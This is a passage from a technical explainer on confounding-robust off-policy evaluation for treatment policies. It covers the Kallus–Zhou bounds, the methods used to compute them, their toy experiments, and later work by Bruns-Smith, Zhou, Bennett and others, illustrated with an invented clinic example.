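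Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that the resulting bounds are tight when there are two actions. With more actions, the bounds can again be too wide, because they don't require the probabilities of the different actions to sum to one for each hidden value. Suppose clinicians choose each of three drugs a third of the time and Γ is 2. The probability of any one drug can then be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.5. The worst case for each drug, taken by itself, generally sets its probability to one of these limits for each hidden value, but no three numbers chosen from 0.2 and 0.5 add to 1. A policy that mixes all three drugs in the same state therefore can't face all three worst cases at once. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) constrains all the actions in a state together and limits how strongly the hidden variable can affect transitions. The resulting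 bounds are sharper than those of the paper's own linear program.

The repair also allows the bounds to be computed faster. Kallus and Zhou observe that their set of possible transition probabilities doesn't split into separate sets for each state. This makes the search NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known that works in every case. Equation 7 is one of the constraints that tie the states together. Without it, and with a separate sum for each state and action, the probabilities in one state no longer restrict those in another. Later methods use this independence to compute bounds much faster.

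### Three ways to search

Kallus and Zhou computed the bounds in their experiments with Gurobi 9, a commercial optimisation program, which searched over w and g at once using branch and bound. This method divides the possible solutions into regions, calculates an optimistic limit on how good the solutions in each region could be, and discards regions that can't beat the best solution found so far. Each problem took seconds to solve, but the largest environment had only nine grid squares. Kallus and Zhou say that the approach doesn't scale even to moderately sized state spaces.

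Kallus and Zhou also show that a finite linear program could give the exact answer. This reformulation, a disjunctive program, replaces the products of unknowns with many either-or cases. They don't recommend it because its size grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Semidefinite relaxation, a standard way to approximate problems with products of unknowns, would take on the order of |S|⁹ operations per iteration, so doubling the number of states would multiply the operations by 512.

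For larger problems, Kallus and Zhou propose Algorithm 1, a local search. Once g is fixed, the balance equation and the scale condition form an ordinary system of linear equations with one solution for w. The policy's value is therefore a function of g alone, and its gradient shows which small changes in the weights would lower or raise it most quickly. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Solve a linear program with |S| unknowns for the w that comes closest to balance under the current g.
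2. Hold that w fixed and solve another linear program, with |S|²|A| unknowns, for the admissible g nearest to the current one that achieves exact balance.
3. Move g a short way along the gradient and bring it back within its limits. The steps get shorter as the search goes on.

The algorithm returns the g with the best value found. A gradient step usually breaks the balance equation, so the algorithm uses linear programs to find a point where the equation holds again, though not necessarily the nearest one.

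Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that nothing guarantees this search covers the whole range, and thought this significantly weakened the method's usefulness for drawing robust conclusions. If the search for the maximum stops early, it returns a value the policy could have, but larger values may also be possible. In the clinic at Γ = 3, a search that stopped at p = 0.65 and q = 0.4 would give an upper bound of 0.533 and exclude the true value. Stopping the search for the minimum early is more dangerous, because a lower bound that is too high can make a harmful policy look safe.

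The objection holds for Algorithm 1 but not for branch and bound, where the optimistic limits on the remaining regions give a safe outer bound even if the program stops early. The published paper recommends solving the problem directly with Gurobi when there are few states. For problems too large for that, it offers only the local search, with no certificate of how far the result is from the true bound. A third reviewer doubted that using |S|²|A| unknowns would be computationally feasible for even moderately large problems.

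### What more data guarantees

The derivation so far treats the recorded frequencies as exact, but in practice they are estimated from a finite sample. Kallus and Zhou show in Theorem 3 that as the estimated frequencies approach the true ones, the estimated bounds approach the bounds that exact frequencies would give, though a gap between the lower and upper bounds remains however large the sample.

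The theorem doesn't give a margin of error for any particular sample. Suppose the analyst has 100 treated records from each state, and both success rates happen to be about one standard error low, at 0.55 and 0.25. If the overall treatment rate is still one half, the estimated range at Γ = 3 is 0.208 to 0.625. A true value of 0.65 is compatible with the exact frequencies and with Γ, but this range excludes it.

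A confidence interval for each bound would allow for such errors. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that bounds without one can be too tight. They constructed an estimator whose error is approximately normal in large samples, so an analyst can calculate a standard error and widen the range accordingly. The 2020 consistency theorem provides neither a standard error nor a rate at which the estimated bounds converge.

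## Experiments, later methods and the decision to deploy

### Two toy problems

Kallus and Zhou tested their bounds on two small simulations, where they could calculate a policy's true value and check whether the range contained it. One is a random walk between two states, worth 1 and 2. A hidden variable with two values, redrawn each period, affects the next state. The behaviour policy takes action 1 with probability 1/4 under one hidden value and 3/4 under the other, so in the records it appears to take each action with probability 1/2. The true Γ is therefore 3, as in the invented clinic.

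The true value of the evaluation policy is 1.5, halfway between the two rewards. Kallus and Zhou repeated the test with a range of transition probabilities, and at Γ = 3 the bounds contained 1.5 every time. This follows from the theory when the analyst has the right Γ, so the result is mainly a check on the derivation and the code. It doesn't test how well the method works when the analyst doesn't know Γ.

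The preprint's appendix reports that Kallus and Zhou used a trajectory of 40,000 steps and 25 values of Γ, from 1.10 to 5.47. It also compares the local search with the exact one. The local search became more stable when they kept the best value found at any smaller Γ. This is legitimate, since weights that are admissible at a small Γ remain admissible at a larger one. But the range from an exact search can never shrink as Γ rises, so it wouldn't need this correction, and the local search evidently failed to find the best value at times.

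The other simulation is a three-by-three grid with a reward of 1 at a goal and −0.3 on hazard squares. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips east or west. The hidden variable is wind. When a strong westward wind blows, an agent that tries to go east stays where it is, and any other move takes it west. The behaviour policy's choice of moves depends on the wind, so as to avoid the hazards, but the records omit the wind.

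Kallus and Zhou used this grid to see how much data they needed to estimate the bounds. They computed bounds from trajectories of 250 to 10,000 steps, averaged over 50 replications, and plotted the difference from the bound at 10,000 steps. The bounds stabilised as the trajectories grew, with a finite-sample bias that tended to be larger at larger Γ. This is probably because a larger Γ allows larger weights on transitions that appear only a few times in the data, and a search for the extreme value favours whichever of these happen to be over- or under-represented. Since the bound at 10,000 steps is itself an estimate, the plot shows that the bounds stabilise but not how close they are to the exact ones.

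They also computed bounds for mixtures of a uniformly random policy with either the policy that would be optimal if the wind never blew or the best policy for an agent that can't sense the wind. The weight on the non-random policy ranged from 0.3 to 0.8.

Both experiments are toy problems, with two and nine observed states, and in both the hidden variable is drawn anew at each step, as the method assumes. Neither shows what happens when that assumption fails, or whether the range for a policy's value computed from real records would be narrow enough to help anyone decide.

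### From a range to a decision

Suppose a hospital is considering replacing current practice with a new policy. It can estimate the value of current practice directly from its records. If the lower bound for the new policy is above that value, the new policy is better under every kind of confounding that the assumptions allow, and the hospital has a case for adopting it. If the upper bound is below that value, the hospital can reject the policy. If the value of current practice falls between the bounds, the records cannot show which is better, and the hospital needs other evidence.

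The invented clinic is in this last position. At Γ = 3, the range for "always treat" is 0.25 to 0.667, which includes current practice's value of 0.444. The true value of "always treat" is 0.571, so the clinic would gain by adopting it, but it cannot establish that from its records.

A conclusion about a policy is only as reliable as the assumed Γ. An analyst who assumed a Γ of 1.05, for example, would wrongly reject "always treat".

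A trial would help, though more records of the same kind wouldn't. If the clinic chose 500 Good and 500 Bad patient-periods regardless of severity and treated them all, it would expect success rates near 0.7 and 0.4. The estimated long-run value would then be about 0.57, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.04, which is well above 0.444. Recording severity from now on would also settle the question, because the analyst could then apply the correct weights.

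In their Broader Impact statement, Kallus and Zhou recommend using the bounds to guide further investigation, data collection or investment in a randomised trial, "rather than as an outright replacement for any of these". They still consider offline evaluation crucial before a trial, because testing a bad policy can harm participants. On this view, an inconclusive range can still be useful. The clinic's range shows that "always treat" could be much better than current practice, which is a reason to pay for a trial. It also shows that the policy could be much worse, which is a reason to start small and watch closely.

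In the statement, Kallus and Zhou also warn that the method evaluates average welfare, which can combine benefits to some people with harm to others. For example, if a new policy raised the share of Good periods from 0.444 to 0.65 for four fifths of patients and lowered it to 0.25 for the rest, the average would still rise to 0.57. They suggest separate evaluations for protected subgroups, but this works only for groups that the records identify. They add that if the records don't represent the population, the evaluation will give too much weight to some people and too little to others.

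Another warning concerns overlap, which means that the behaviour policy takes the evaluation policy's actions often enough for the records to be informative. If the invented clinicians treated only 10% of the time, with the same recorded success rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the range for "always treat" at Γ = 3 would widen from 0.25–0.667 to 0.14–0.82. Sampling error would also grow, because each treated record would stand for many more patients. If they never treated anyone, the records would contain no outcomes for treated patients.

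### Larger problems and learning a policy

Kallus and Zhou ended their paper by noting that it lacked a way to handle infinite state spaces and a way to learn robust policies. David Bruns-Smith and Zhou supplied both in a 2023 paper. Their method builds on fitted-Q-evaluation, which estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The analyst starts with a rough guess at Q, uses regression to predict each record's reward plus the estimated value of its next state, takes the prediction as the new Q, and repeats. The regression can use any method, including a neural network, so the state space can be infinite.

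To make this robust, Bruns-Smith and Zhou replace the average value of the next state with its worst case, for which they have a formula. If π is the recorded probability of the action, the limits on the weights imply that the true chance of any transition is at least

α = π + (1 − π)/Γ

times the recorded chance, and at most π + Γ(1 − π) times. The worst case puts as much probability as possible on the worst next states and as little as possible on the rest. Since the probabilities must still sum to one, the share of recorded outcomes that can get the higher multiple is exactly 1/(1 + Γ). The worst-case average is therefore

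α × (average over all next states) + (1 − α) × (average over the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of them).

In the invented clinic at Γ = 3, α is 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 2/3, and the formula uses the worst quarter of outcomes. A Good next period counts as 1 and a Bad one as 0. Of treated patients who start Good, 40% turn Bad, so the worst quarter are all Bad and average 0. The worst-case chance of staying Good is therefore 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.4. For patients who start Bad, the worst-case chance of turning Good is 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. These match the lower limits found earlier by direct calculation, so they give the same lower bound of 0.25.

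The 2020 method needed a nonconvex search over all the states at once, whereas this formula handles each state and action separately. The formula does need a second regression to estimate the cut-off for the worst outcomes. Bruns-Smith and Zhou adjust the main regression so that small errors in the cut-off have little effect on the result.

Fitted-Q-iteration uses the same step to learn a policy, choosing the action with the best worst case in each state. In the clinic, it would favour waiting for Good patients, because their worst-case chance of staying Good is 0.433 if they wait and 0.4 if they are treated. For Bad patients, the two actions tie at 0.2. The guaranteed value rises from 0.25 to 0.261. But the true value of waiting when Good and treating when Bad is 0.444, which is no better than current practice and well below the 0.571 of "always treat". The policy with the best guarantee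 needn't be a good policy, and here the guarantee is too low to justify a change.

The bounds can also help a learner that is allowed to experiment. Because the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step, a learner that acts on the observed state alone faces an ordinary MDP and can use standard methods of learning by trial. Many of these methods are "optimistic", meaning they try whichever action could still turn out best. Bruns-Smith and Zhou show how to start such a method with bounds from the records, so that it skips actions whose upper bounds are already too low for them to be the best choice.

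Kallus and Zhou tested their method in simulations and on real records of sepsis treatment. The test on real records shows that the method can run on such data, but it can't show that the bounds are correct, because nobody knows the true value of a policy that no hospital has tried.

A later version is retitled *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*. The new title emphasises that the observed states and actions should behave like a Markov process. Grouping the records by earlier states and treatments tests this property.

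### Limits on transitions instead of actions

In 2024, Bennett and colleagues addressed two remaining weaknesses. Earlier bounds were loose for more than two actions and had no margin of error. The new method limits the transitions directly instead of limiting how hidden information affects the choice of action. The true chance of each transition must lie between 1/Λ and Λ times its recorded chance. The analyst chooses Λ and can vary it by state and action. With this limit, the bounds are sharp for any number of actions.

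Λ is on a different scale from Γ. In the clinic, the true chance of recovery under treatment is 0.4 and the recorded chance is 0.3. Among treated patients who were Good, the true chance of turning Bad is 0.3 and the recorded chance is 0.4. The smallest Λ that allows for both differences is 4/3. The range for "always treat" is then 0.30 to 0.571, with the true value at the upper end. At Λ = 3, the range is 0.11 to 0.85. Any confounding that satisfies a given Γ also satisfies a Λ of the same size, so an analyst who uses the Γ value for Λ gets valid bounds, but they are much wider than necessary.

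Λ may also be harder to judge than Γ, because it combines the clinicians' reactions with the effect of the hidden variable on patients.

Λ can account for differences between settings as well as confounding. A hospital might want to adopt a policy that another hospital has already used, but its own patients may respond somewhat differently. Bennett and colleagues' bounds then give the policy's best and worst values if the transitions shift by up to a factor of Λ. These bounds are useful even if the records come from the policy being evaluated, because a change in the transitions also changes how often patients reach each state.

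The later methods use discounted values, whereas the 2020 paper uses a long-run average. Each period's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's, where γ is below 1, so early periods matter more and the starting state affects the result. With γ = 0.9 and rewards scaled so that a patient who is always Good scores 1, the true value of "always treat" in the clinic is 0.63 for a patient who starts Good and 0.49 for one who starts Bad. Both approach 0.571 as γ approaches 1. An analyst who compares a discounted bound with current practice must discount the rewards under current practice in the same way.

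The estimator combines the worst-case Q, the cut-off for the worst outcomes, and a density ratio for the states that the policy would visit in the worst case. It starts from the value that Q predicts, then corrects it by adding the average of Q's errors on the records, weighted by the density ratio. An error in Q therefore affects the estimate only when multiplied by another error, either in the density ratio or in Q itself, and cut-off errors enter only as squares. Errors of around 0.1 in these three quantities would contribute about 0.01 to the final error, which is comparable to ordinary sampling error with 10,000 records.

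This makes a confidence bound easy to calculate. For a lower bound that holds with about 95% confidence in large samples, the analyst subtracts 1.64 standard errors from the estimate. If a hospital estimated a lower bound of 0.46 with a standard error of 0.01, the adjusted bound would be 0.4436. Current practice achieves 0.4444 in the clinic, which is below the unadjusted bound but slightly above the adjusted one, so the adjustment would remove the case for adoption.

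Bennett and colleagues also describe two settings in which the bounds remain valid even if some ingredients would still be wrong with unlimited data. The error only widens the range, so a lower bound above the value of current practice is still a reason to adopt the policy.

They tested the estimator on a simulated control problem with a one-dimensional state and two actions. In each of ten replications, they drew 20,000 transitions and estimated the worst-case value with Q alone, with the density ratio alone, and with the combined estimator. The table gives the mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

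| Λ | Q alone | Density ratio alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.7 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 52.6 | 5.7 |

The combined estimator had the smallest error at every Λ. Its advantage over Q alone was very large at Λ = 1, where there is no confounding, but only about 10–20% at higher values, which is less than the variation between replications. The typical error at Λ = 4 was about 0.09, so the estimated bound could be noticeably inaccurate even with 20,000 transitions. Bennett and colleagues also applied the method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients.

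Their method still assumes that the hidden variable is drawn anew in each period. They point out that Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method and other closely related ones make the same assumption, because it allows the worst case to be computed separately for each state and action. Work since 2020 has made the bounds faster to compute and statistically safer, but these methods still do not account for patients' permanent unrecorded traits.

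### Work in 2025 and 2026

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) extended robust learning to complex, high-dimensional problems where an analyst can't rule out hidden confounding. These problems are much larger than the nine-square problem in the 2020 experiments. Their method builds on the Deep Q-Network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

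*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) examines which policy would have done better for a particular patient, given what happened to that patient. The experiment uses a sepsis simulator in which three treatments can each be on or off at every step, and it hides whether the patient has diabetes. To set the limit on hidden influence, the method uses the largest sensitivity among the recorded vital signs as a stand-in for that of diabetes, optionally scaled up or down. This is the same idea as judging a hidden variable by comparison with smoking.

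For each recorded history, the method finds the policy with the best worst-case value. The simulator can then evaluate that policy with diabetes visible, and the results can be compared with those from the true sensitivity. The method found policies that improved on the recorded, suboptimal treatment. This is a more demanding test than the 2020 simulations, because the limit came from recorded variables and diabetes lasts throughout a patient's history. But the success depends on the vital signs being a good guide to the influence of diabetes, and in a real hospital nobody could check this by revealing the hidden variable afterwards.
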